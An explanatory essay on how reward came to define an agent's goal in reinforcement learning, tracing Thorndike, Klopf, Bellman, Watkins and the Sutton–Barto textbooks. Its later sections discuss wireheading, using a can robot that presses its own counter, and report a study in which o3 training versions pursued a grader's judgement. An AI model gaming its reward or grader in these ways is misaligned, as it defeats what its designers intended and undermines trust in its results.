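# How reward came to be treated as the definition of an agent's goal

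## What does it mean to say that reward defines an agent's goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. After acting, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened, and it adjusts its behaviour so that high rewards become more likely. The field usually explains goals in terms of this reward. "A reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem," Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2018 edition of their textbook. Readers have drawn at least three different claims from statements like this one, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

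### The loop of agent and environment

The agent is the program that learns and decides, and the environment is everything it interacts with. They interact in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's third chapter, a walking robot earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a chess program earns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

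Sutton and Barto place anything that the agent cannot change at will on the environment's side of the agent-environment boundary. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, and so does whatever computes the reward, even if that hardware sits inside the robot. Because the boundary depends on control rather than knowledge, an agent may still know a good deal about how its actions produce reward.

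The scheme is abstract enough that researchers apply it to language models almost unchanged. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the first state is a question, and each action is a token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Each later state is the question plus the answer so far. A short function computes the reward by extracting the model's final answer and comparing it with the correct one. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the loop with a diagram based on Sutton and Barto's, and describes reinforcement learning as the basis of modern reasoning models.

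The mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent learns by changing these probabilities.

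### Return, and a robot that collects cans

An agent that always grabbed the largest reward on offer could do badly over time. The quantity to maximize is therefore the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. For a task with no natural end this sum could be infinite, so the usual definition gives later rewards less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

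Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent's task is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Unlike a reward, which scores a single step, a value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a particular policy.

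A simplified version of one of Sutton and Barto's examples shows the definitions at work. A robot collects empty cans in an office. It earns +1 for each can and 0 otherwise. At each step it can search, which finds a can with probability 0.5, or wait for somebody to bring one, which happens with probability 0.2. Leaving the battery out of account, every step looks like the last, so there is only one state. The value $V$ of always searching is the expected reward of the next step plus 0.9 times the value of standing in the same position one step later:

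$$V = 0.5 + 0.9V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9} = 5$$

The same calculation for always waiting gives 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. A robot that tossed a fair coin at each step to choose between searching and waiting would get 3.5. The definition ranks every available policy in this way, and always searching ranks highest.

In this small case the discount factor changes the size of the numbers but not their order, though in other cases it can change the order too. Sutton and Barto's own robot has a battery with a high and a low state, and when the charge is low it can go home to recharge, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot never goes home, because waiting brings in 0.2 cans on average and recharging brings in none. With a discount factor of 0.9, going home beats waiting even if every search drains a full battery. A robot that alternates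 trips home with single searches has an expected return of about 2.4 from a low battery, against 2 for one that always waits. The better behaviour differs even though the rewards are the same, so strictly the reward function and the discount factor define the task together. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its formal account, where together they rank trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) by their return.

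### Signal, function, utility and intention

People use "reward" and "goal" loosely for several things, and the can robot helps to separate them. The reward signal is the number the robot receives at a given step, such as 1 at step seven and 0 at step eight. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers, in this case 1 whenever a can drops into the bin. The signal always matches the function in the mathematics, but a real machine needs a device to turn the rule into numbers. If the counter on the bin jams, the robot receives 0 for a can that the rule scores as 1.

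A utility function scores outcomes, or whole histories, by how desirable they are, whether or not any signal reaches the agent. One example is the number of cans off the floor by evening. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a simple way to derive reward from utility, in which the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. If utility is the number of cans collected, each can earns +1. But if only the first ten cans of the day are worth anything, the eleventh must earn 0, so the reward depends on how many cans came before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward built this way depends in general on the entire history, which may be more than a limited agent or observer can remember.

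The designer also has a goal, which may never have been written down. Somebody who builds a can-collecting robot presumably wants a tidy office. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) observe that an objective such as passenger comfort usually cannot be measured directly, so the designer has to substitute something that can. In their driving examples, trip duration in seconds stands in for saving time, and peak acceleration or jerk for avoiding collisions. The can count similarly stands in for tidiness, so a robot that fills its bin earns a high return even if it knocks over every plant on the way.

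Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out another source of distortion in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which is that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. The robot's designer might add a bonus of 0.3 for every step of searching, in the belief that searching is how to find cans. Searching a floor with no cans on it would then have a return of 3, which is more than the return of 2 for waiting, even though waiting does bring in cans.

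Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example to show how a reward function can differ from what people intend. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above a car that stays parked, though few passengers would agree. They propose a coefficient to measure such disagreement, ranging from 1 when a person and a reward function rank behaviours in the same order to −1 when the orders are opposite.

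### Three claims that are easy to run together

The *task-definition claim* is that the reward defines the task on which the agent is judged. For the can robot, searching is better than waiting because it earns 5 rather than 2. This is a convention about scoring, and it applies to any machine in the office, so even a robot that is programmed always to wait and never learns still scores 2. No experiment could refute the convention, although a designer may come to regret the reward function she chose.

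The *expressive claim* is much broader. It holds that any goal can be written as a scalar reward, and its best-known form is Sutton's reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its scope as "any goal that a designer might conceive of". Someone can accept +1 per can as a good statement of the can robot's task and still doubt that every goal can be written as a reward. Suppose the office manager cares about both cans and quiet, but has no view on how many cans would make up for one interrupted meeting. A reward function has to put both on a single scale, which sets an exchange rate the manager does not have.

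Whether reward can express any goal depends largely on what counts as a goal, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The claim is trivially true if a goal only requires the agent to follow one particular policy, with a definite action for each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward that always works in this case: +1 for the action that policy would pick and −1 for any other. Difficulties arise when a goal must also rank the policies that fall short of the best one.

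The *motivational claim* is that an agent trained on reward comes to pursue reward itself. This is a claim about what training produces inside a machine, so only evidence about trained machines can settle it. When the can robot finds a can, the learning algorithm makes the choices that led there more probable. After enough repetitions, the robot learns to search, but it could be pursuing reward, cans, or anything that happened to accompany cans during training, such as shiny cylinders.

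Vladimir Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguishes being optimized for something from optimizing for it. Mikulik observes that in the standard arrangement, the policy chooses each action without using the reward, which the algorithm uses only between actions to adjust the policy. Suppose engineers finish training the can robot, freeze its policy and disconnect the counter. If the robot never sensed the counter's reading, it will go on searching exactly as before. The designer still calculates an expected return of 5, though no reward arrives. So one can hold that reward defines the robot's task without holding that the robot is after reward.

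That leaves the motivational claim unproven for this robot, but it could still be true of a more capable system, which might model the process that grades it and aim for a high grade. The question is hard to settle by watching a robot fill its bin because, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues changed what language models believed about their grader so that the two aims called for different behaviour. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, then often followed the grader's judgement.

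The textbook's wording makes it easy to confuse the two claims. Sutton and Barto say that the reward signal defines the goal of the *problem*, then write two sentences later that the *agent's* "sole objective" is to maximize its total reward. The second statement only repeats the task-definition claim if it describes the exercise, but if it describes a trained machine, it is the motivational claim, which nothing in the mathematics of return supports.

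### Two uses of the word "goal"

The word "goal" is also confusing. Earlier in the same chapter, Sutton and Barto describe a man named Phil making breakfast, guided at each step by goals such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. These are concrete achievements that Phil can finish, unlike maximizing total reward. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, remark that the word "lives a conflicted life" in reinforcement learning, and they consider defining it in terms of return limiting.

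*Two notions of a goal*, a post from December 2025, distinguishes target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from a success metric, the magnitude that represents how valuable a state is. The post classes the output of a reward function as a success metric. In these terms, the can under the printer is a target state for the robot, and the return measures its success. If one person says the robot's goal is "cans" and another says it is "reward", they may therefore not disagree, since one is naming what the robot aims at and the other how to score it. They do disagree if one of them thinks that the robot aims at the reward itself. Wireheading means getting reward by acting on the reward signal or its source instead of doing the intended task, as the robot would if it pressed its own can counter.

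## Where did the idea come from before the textbooks?

In reinforcement learning, reward is used to adjust the program's behaviour, and the designer judges the program by the sum of its rewards. Until the late 1980s these uses had mostly separate histories. Psychologists studied events that change behaviour, which they called reinforcement. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, calculated how to maximize a payoff. Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes these as independent lines of work that later merged.

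### Reinforcement as an event that changes behaviour

The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat worked a latch, and found that they escaped faster with practice. In 1911 he explained this with the law of effect. If a response to a situation is "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal", the animal connects the response more firmly with that situation and is more likely to repeat it there. Discomfort weakens the connection. The law describes how habits change, and does not require the cat to foresee satisfaction or aim at it. Greater satisfaction strengthens the connection more, but Thorndike did not add up satisfactions over the cat's life.

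B. F. Skinner, who developed the study of operant conditioning from the 1930s, defined a reinforcer purely by its effect, as anything that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. By this definition, a food pellet that leaves a rat's behaviour unchanged is not a reinforcer. Other psychologists wanted to know what reinforcers have in common. A university course text, *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, contrasts Clark Hull's theory, which tied reinforcement to the reduction of a biological drive, with theories in which an event may reinforce behaviour in one situation but not in another.

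Computing pioneer Alan Turing took up the idea in a 1948 report. He sketched a machine that chooses at random when it has no instruction for its present configuration and records the choice tentatively. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them permanent. Barto quotes this part of the rule in a 2019 memoir, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*. Turing's stimuli have no magnitude, and the machine never adds them up.

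In 1954 Marvin Minsky's doctoral thesis described an analog learning machine made of components he called SNARCs, for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player with a matchbox for each position in the game. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the possible moves, and the operator drew one at random to choose a move. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result. Successful moves became more likely, although nothing in the boxes represented winning. Because a whole game produces a single result, this kind of learner also needs a way to determine which moves deserve the credit. Minsky named this the credit assignment problem in 1961.

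Most researchers then moved to supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer. In his memoir, Barto blames the shift on a confusion between evaluating an output and correcting it. An error measures how far a machine's output was from the correct one, while a reward only evaluates the output, much as a critic can dislike a film without knowing how to improve it. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a reward-driven network in 1954, but their next paper was entirely about pattern classification and generalization.

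Sutton told AIhub that it was "just amazing" that reward and penalty had not really been present in AI and engineering. But the 1998 textbook lists exceptions, including Michie, John Andreae in New Zealand and the Russian work on learning automata, and it traces the use of the term "reinforcement learning" in engineering to the 1960s.

### Payoff as a term in a calculation

The other line of work began with the study of choice rather than learning. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, that person chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some number. They called this number utility, and it summarizes the person's preferences.

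In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for decisions that unfold in steps, and in 1957 he introduced the Markov decision process. His central idea was that the value of a state under the best plan can be calculated from the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V(x) = \max_a \left[ R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_y P_{xy}(a)\, V(y) \right]$$

Here $R(x,a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ in state $x$, and $P_{xy}(a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $y$. In 1960 Ron Howard added policy iteration, in which the analyst calculates a policy's value in each state, switches to any action that looks better given those values, and repeats until no switch helps.

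Suppose the analyst starts the can-collecting robot with the policy of always waiting, which is worth 2. Searching once and then going back to waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, so the analyst switches to always searching, which is worth 5. Waiting once and then searching is worth only 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, so the procedure stops.

In dynamic programming, the analyst knows every payoff and probability in advance and can finish the calculation before the robot moves. For this reason, Barto, Sutton and Watkins say in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, a 1989 conference paper, that dynamic programming is not a learning method. The payoffs also differ from Skinner's reinforcers because they don't have to change anyone's behaviour to count as payoffs.

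### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher, combined reinforcement with maximization, though without Bellman's mathematics. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), he began with an analogy between nervous systems and societies, in which a neuron is like a person. Citing Aristotle's view that all human action aims at happiness, he reasoned that people are hedonists and that neurons must be too. Klopf admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous, but said he pursued it because experiments in neurophysiology and psychology seemed to support it.

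Klopf equated pleasure with depolarization, the electrical change that excites a neuron, and pain with hyperpolarization, which inhibits it. In his model, if more excitation arrives in the second or so after a neuron fires, the neuron strengthens the excitatory synapses that made it fire. If inhibition arrives instead, it strengthens the inhibitory synapses that were active at the time. Klopf took this scheme from Skinner and applied it to a single cell.

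Klopf concluded from this mechanism that neurons, and the animals they control, seek to maximize excitation minus inhibition. He called such a system a heterostat, opposing the common view that organisms are homeostats, which try to keep their internal conditions steady. The mechanism shows only that excitation strengthens whatever led to it, and perhaps that a neuron will come to receive more excitation over time. Saying that the neuron *seeks* excitation adds a claim about motive. Klopf meant that claim literally, because he held that a neuron's depolarization is itself elementary pleasure. Barto and Sutton therefore started from a theory of neurons that already included the claim about motive.

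The Air Force paid a group at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, to find out whether the hypothesis had merit. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton followed as a graduate student about a year later. Both recalled the project in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview about their 2024 Turing Award. Barto called the hypothesis "kind of a crazy idea", because researchers then treated neurons as logic gates.

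The project's final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), corrects some details of these recollections. Barto's memoir places Klopf in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, but Klopf signed the report as project engineer at the Avionics Laboratory, which funded the project jointly with that office. Barto told *Communications of the ACM* that they had five years of freedom, but the contract ran for three, from September 1977 to August 1980. Later funding could account for the difference.

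In an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast series *Machine Learning*, Sutton credited Klopf with noticing that something had been lost when the field turned to supervised learning. Barto and Sutton's 1981 review of adaptive networks supports this recollection on the main scientific point. They had reached much the same view by then, and concluded that nobody had studied networks built from goal-seeking components of this kind.

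Barto and Sutton changed Klopf's theory as they tested it. Klopf's neuron treated all its inputs as pleasant or painful. The 1981 report describes problems with models in which a change in any input acts as reinforcement, then considers models that reserve certain input lines for reinforcement. The preface to the 1998 textbook keeps this narrower version, but the learner no longer has to be a neuron and excitation no longer has to be pleasure. It describes the original idea as "a learning system that wants something", which adapts its behaviour to maximize "a special signal from its environment".

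Barto and Sutton also record a point of Klopf's that counts against reading so much into the signal. Evolution favours organisms whose strategies help them survive and reproduce, but those strategies need not aim directly at survival and reproduction. Mikulik applies the same reasoning to trained machines by distinguishing between being optimized for something and optimizing for it.

### The pole-balancer and its failure signal

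The project's best-known machine had to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart back and forth along a track. Michie and a colleague had set a learning program the same task in 1968. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) argued that an element inside an adaptive network faces a learning problem at least as hard as this one. Pole-balancing therefore tested the kind of learning that a single Klopf-style component would have to do.

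The system learned only from a failure signal, which arrived when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart reached the end of the track. The mistake that caused the failure might have happened many pushes earlier, so the designers used two elements. The associative search element chose the pushes, and the adaptive critic element learned to predict the outcome so that it could evaluate each push immediately.

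The critic's evaluation is the difference between successive predictions, adjusted for anything received in between:

$$\delta = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Suppose failure counts as −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic has learned to value an upright pole at −0.1 and a badly leaning one at −0.8. A push that takes the pole from upright to leaning scores 0 + 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 = −0.62, so the system becomes less likely to repeat it, even though the pole hasn't fallen. A push that returns a leaning pole to upright scores 0 + 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.8 = +0.71, even though the environment never sends a positive signal. If the leaning pole does fall, the score is only −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, because the critic had already predicted most of the penalty. In its first hundred attempts, the real system learned to keep the pole up for more than 60,000 time steps.

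The method came from animal psychology. Sutton explained it to Mitchell using the example of an animal that presses a bar for food and hears the machinery start up just before the food arrives. The sound becomes rewarding in itself, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. In the pole-balancer, a change in the critic's prediction had the same function as the sound. So the number used to adjust the machine's behaviour at each step was different from the failure signal that defined success.

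It was also unclear what the machine was maximizing. In 1989, Barto and colleagues were still asking about the critic's algorithm, "What computational task does this algorithm solve, and how does it solve it?"

### Watkins puts the learner inside the decision process

The answer came largely from Chris Watkins, who was then working on AI at Philips Research Labs in England. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a short history on his web page, he recalls interrupting a talk at a 1987 workshop in California to ask about animal learning. Sutton then introduced himself and gave him a copy of the 1983 paper. Watkins read it repeatedly and thought it was "like a new small island", unconnected to any other theory. In the company library, he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the decision maker already knew the whole decision process. Watkins wondered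 what would happen if a small animal lived inside such a process and had to discover it one step at a time.

The abstract of Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), starts from behavioural ecology, where researchers already used dynamic programming to calculate the best behaviour for an animal. The payoff in such work is typically survival or offspring, which the ecologist counts but the animal does not receive as a signal. Watkins thought it implausible that animals carry out these calculations, and asked how they could learn the best policy from experience. An animal can learn only from what it receives, so the payoff also had to be something the animal experienced.

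His simplest method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $y$, the learner moves the estimate by a small fraction $\beta$ towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \beta \left[ r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b) - Q(x,a) \right]$$

The term $r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b)$ is Bellman's calculation with one observed outcome in place of the average over all possible ones. If the can robot starts with every estimate at 0, moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards this term after each action, and finds a can on its first search, its estimate for searching rises to 0.1. With enough experience and gradually smaller adjustments, the estimate approaches 5, the figure an analyst would calculate from the known probabilities. The same $r$ changes the robot's behaviour and counts towards the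 total on which the designer judges it.

Barto and colleagues explicitly say that payoffs correspond to what psychologists call primary reinforcers, and that the values a critic estimates correspond to secondary reinforcers. *Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, a companion chapter by Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990), presents this synthesis mainly for non-engineers interested in animal learning. The pole-balancer now had a definite objective, which was to maximize return. If failure is a payoff of −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a fall on the tenth step gives a return of about −0.39 and a fall on the fiftieth about −0.006, so maximizing return means delaying the fall.

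The correspondence depends on a proof that learning from $r$ leads to the policy with the highest return. Watkins announced a proof in his thesis abstract, but in his web history he calls it a sketch and credits Peter Dayan with spotting a gap, which the two of them closed in 1992. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the learner keep trying every action in every state. For example, a robot that never searches receives no reinforcement for searching, even though searching would bring more reward.

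The 1983 algorithm was less isolated from earlier work than Watkins thought. According to the 1998 textbook, Barto and Sutton discovered in 1981 that Ian Witten had published a closely related learning rule in 1977, as part of a controller for Markov decision processes. Paul Werbos had also argued since 1977 for combining trial-and-error learning with dynamic programming. Watkins worked out the connection in full, and his colleagues adopted it quickly. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) described reinforcement learning to control engineers as a direct approach to adaptive optimal control.

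### What the merger hid

After the merger, "reward" covered things that the older traditions had kept apart. Psychologists identify a reinforcer by observing its effect on behaviour, while operations researchers decide what counts as payoff before anybody acts. Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* shows how broad the new usage could be. It defines the overall task as maximizing average reward over the long run, and calls the same quantity "reward (or cost)" in its central equation. Its program, Dyna, learned a maze partly from real moves and partly from imagined ones, whose rewards were calculated from its own model of the maze. With a hundred imagined moves for each real one, so that most of the rewards it learned from were calculated, Dyna had generally found the best route by its fourth trip.

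The practice of adding up rewards was also borrowed. It came from dynamic programming, which needs a total that breaks into parts, whereas Thorndike's law doesn't involve adding satisfactions together. In his undated lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, Watkins calls return "an artificial construct". He starts with the idea that some complete paths through the world are more desirable than others, and notes that scoring each path by adding up its segments is a convenience. Suppose ten routes lead into a state and ten lead out. Someone might assign unrelated values to the 100 complete paths, but an additive score is built from only 20 numbers, one for each half-path. The remedy for this limitation is to include more of the past in the state. A shopper's state, for example, has to include what is already in the basket. Watkins also asks whether evolution could plausibly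 supply an animal with a reward function at all, a question that does not arise when an analyst writes the payoffs down.

The merger also made it harder to tell what is maximizing reward, since it is the analyst in Howard's procedure but the neuron in Klopf's theory. "The agent maximizes reward" can therefore express either the task-definition claim or the motivational claim.

*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that the later theory of intelligence as reward maximization descends from *Homo economicus*, the self-interested chooser of economic models, and overlaps with radical behaviourism, Skinner's school. This roughly fits the two lines of descent, but neither supplied the idea that an agent wants things. Barto and Sutton got that idea from Klopf. Bellman's equation applies whether or not the machine being controlled wants anything, and Skinner tried to explain behaviour without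 appealing to wants.

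## What did Sutton and Barto's textbook say, and how did it change?

Sutton and Barto wrote their 1998 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, for a one-semester course, and it gave students the merged idea of reward in a few short passages. The second edition, published in 2018, is about twice as long. Both editions define the agent's goal by reward, often in the same words. But in the second edition Sutton and Barto changed what they wrote about an agent's power over its own reward and added a much broader claim about what reward can express.

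| Passage | 1998 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1.3: what defines the goal | The reward function | The reward signal |
| Section 1.3: the agent's power over reward | The reward function must be "unalterable by the agent" | No statement |
| Section 3.1: where the reward computation lies | Outside the agent, which cannot change it arbitrarily | The same |
| Section 3.2: the reward hypothesis | Absent | Stated in full |
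| Section 3.2: an agent that decrees its own reward | Ruled out, with a reason | Absent |
| Choosing a good reward | A warning in section 3.2 | The same warning, plus sections 17.4 and 17.6 |

### The agent that may not decree its reward

Section 1.3 of the 1998 edition introduces the reward function as a rule that gives each state, or each state-action pair, a number for its "intrinsic desirability". For animals, Sutton and Barto are willing to equate reward with feelings of pleasure and pain, an idea that recalls Klopf's theory of neurons. They conclude that because rewards are the defining features of the agent's problem, the reward function "must necessarily be unalterable by the agent". The agent may respond to a low reward by changing its policy, but not by changing the reward function.

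The reasoning is that the problem stays fixed only if the reward rule does. The can robot's two policies are worth 5 and 2 because the robot gets +1 for each can. If it could switch to a rule that gave +1 for standing still, those values could no longer be used to compare two ways of doing the same task.

In Section 3.2, Sutton and Barto remark that newcomers are sometimes surprised that the environment computes the rewards, since animals detect food, hunger and pain inside their own bodies. They answer that the boundary between agent and environment is at the limit of the agent's control, not at the surface of its body, so even a robot's energy reserves and the position of its limbs belong to the environment. In their example of a can-collecting robot, the learning agent is only the component that decides whether to search, wait or recharge, and the battery it monitors is part of the environment.

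Sutton and Barto draw the line there because they think an agent's ultimate goal should be something over which it has "imperfect control". The agent should not be able to "simply decree that the reward has been received" the way it chooses an action, since it could then reach its goal without doing anything else. They do allow an agent to define internal rewards for itself, and they note that many learning methods do this. The critic in the pole-balancer, which scored each push long before any failure signal arrived, is close to what they describe.

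### Why this is a stipulation

In these passages, Sutton and Barto adopt a convention about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. They are not reporting what machines can or cannot do. They write that "we place the reward source outside of the agent", and they call the boundary's position "convenient". They also let it move. One robot may contain several agents with different boundaries, and the boundary becomes definite only after someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards.

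Exercise 3.3, in both editions, is about this choice. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these levels or whether it is "a free choice".

Suppose the can robot's software can write any number into the memory cell meant to hold its reward. Under the convention, anything the agent can change arbitrarily is part of the agent, so the cell's contents do not count as reward. The designer must define the reward using something outside the agent. An engineer could still build this robot, and a learning algorithm could still read the cell, but under the convention the engineer would not yet have specified a reinforcement learning task.

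Now suppose that the software cannot write to the cell, but the robot's arm can reach the can counter and press it. The arm may miss, so the robot's control is imperfect and the counter stays in the environment. If every press adds 1 and the arm in fact never misses, a robot that presses at each step has a return of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10,$$

which is twice the return for searching. The designer intended to pay only for cans, and by that intended rule a press earns nothing, but the robot learns from the numbers that reach it.

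In the textbook's sense, this robot has not altered its reward function either. A press would have earned 1 from the beginning, whether or not the designer had noticed. The same description covers a robot that rewires the counter to tick by itself, because the wiring is part of the environment's state and rewiring is an action that changes that state. Any such change can be described this way, so no machine could be an exception to "unalterable by the agent". The phrase is therefore a matter of definition rather than a finding about machines, which could have exceptions.

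The 1998 passages are more useful in practice as advice to engineers, who can mount the counter where the robot's arm cannot reach it. But they don't establish what a robot will do if its builder ignores the advice or misjudges the length of the arm. Later writers on wireheading took a close interest in that question.

### What became of "unalterable"

Sutton and Barto rewrote section 1.3 in stages. In a draft of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning* dated 2014 and 2015, the reward signal defines the goal, replacing the reward function of the 1998 edition. Rewards are only "analogous to the experiences of pleasure or pain". The draft drops the word "unalterable" but keeps the restriction. The reward depends on the agent's action and the state of its environment, and "The agent cannot alter the process that does this."

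The draft explains the restriction using Phil, the man making breakfast. The learning agent that directs Phil's behaviour might receive different rewards for the same breakfast depending on his hunger and mood. These are features of Phil's body, which is part of this internal agent's environment. The agent can influence its reward only through its actions, either directly or by changing the environment's state.

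The draft's wording is easier to mistake for a fact about machines. The 1998 sentence began "As such" and stated what must hold if rewards are to define a problem, whereas the draft states flatly that the agent cannot do something. But the draft also shows more clearly how little the restriction excludes, because pressing a counter is an action that changes the environment's state.

The final text of the 2018 edition has neither sentence. Section 1.3 now goes directly from describing rewards as the defining features of the problem to describing the reward signal as "the primary basis for altering the policy". Sutton and Barto also removed section 3.2's passage about newcomers and decreed rewards, which included the remark that a goal should be something over which the agent has imperfect control.

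Sutton and Barto kept the convention itself. In section 3.1 they still treat the reward computation as external because it defines the agent's task, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". That sentence is the same in both editions. The 2018 edition omits the accompanying example of an agent that declares its own reward received, which was the closest these passages came to describing wireheading.

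Section 1.4 of the 2014–2015 draft also addresses what Sutton and Barto call a common misunderstanding. They explain that an agent whose goal is to maximize reward does not necessarily reach the maximum, but "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Section 1.4 of the complete March 2018 draft of *Reinforcement Learning* does not include this paragraph.

The paragraph would have helped readers understand the task-definition claim, since a can-collecting robot that never does better than 3.5 still has the same task as one that reaches 5. It would not have discouraged the motivational claim, because the phrase "always trying" places the aim inside the agent.

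### The reward hypothesis arrives

The largest addition to section 3.2 is the reward hypothesis, according to which everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of a "received scalar signal (called reward)".

In this sentence, "received" means that the signal must reach the agent, so the number of cans off the floor by evening would count only if it were sent to the robot. "Scalar" means that the signal is a single number, however many things the designer cares about. "Expected value" means that, if each can earns +1, collecting five cans for certain is as good as an even chance of collecting ten or none. A designer who especially wants to avoid an empty bin would have to reflect that in the rewards, for instance by giving a larger reward for the first can than for the tenth.

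Other parts of the sentence are open to interpretation. "Cumulative sum" does not mention a discount factor, although Sutton and Barto define return both with and without one in the chapter's next section. "Well thought of" does not specify how natural or convenient the representation must be. That makes it hard to say what would refute the hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues set out to replace the informal wording with exact conditions.

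The sentence is also about what people mean by goals, so it covers Phil's reasons for making breakfast as well as a robot's reasons for picking up cans. This makes it much broader than any engineer needs to specify a task.

Sutton and Barto present the reward hypothesis as a restatement of a smaller claim. They first write that the agent's goal, informally, is to maximize the total reward it receives in the long run, and then add, "We can clearly state this informal idea as the reward hypothesis". The informal idea is the task-definition claim, which says how to score an agent that somebody has already placed in a reinforcement learning problem. The hypothesis is the expressive claim that every goal fits this form. One can accept the informal idea for the can robot and chess programs and still reject the hypothesis, but a reader who takes the hypothesis for a clearer version of the informal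 idea will not notice that it adds a claim they could reject.

### Who proposed it, and when

The reward hypothesis came after the textbook's first edition. Taha dates it to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, an account of a conference session with Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas. Bowling and colleagues likewise credit Sutton and cite a 2004 work of his before they cite the textbook. Their wording ends with "(reward)", where the 2018 edition has "(called reward)".

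In the historical notes to chapter 3 of the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto credit the computer scientist Michael Littman with suggesting the reward hypothesis, citing a personal communication. Their one-sentence note does not specify whether he suggested the idea, the name or the wording. On the slides for their conference talk, Bowling and colleagues put "Rich Sutton and Michael Littman" under the quoted hypothesis, which is probably the fairest short attribution.

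Sutton and Barto added the hypothesis in 2018, so papers that credit it to the 1998 edition are mistaken. They inserted it between two passages that are consecutive in Section 3.2 of the 1998 edition: the remark about cumulative reward in the long run and the paragraph that calls the use of a reward signal one of the most distinctive features of the field.

The mistake is understandable, because the 1998 edition does make a broad claim about reward. In section 3.1, Sutton and Barto propose that "any problem of learning goal-directed behavior can be reduced to three signals", whatever the objective. The signals are the agent's actions, the states and the rewards. But this proposal is about learning problems, and they immediately add that the framework may not be enough "to represent all decision-learning problems usefully". The hypothesis has no such qualification and covers everything people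 mean by a purpose.

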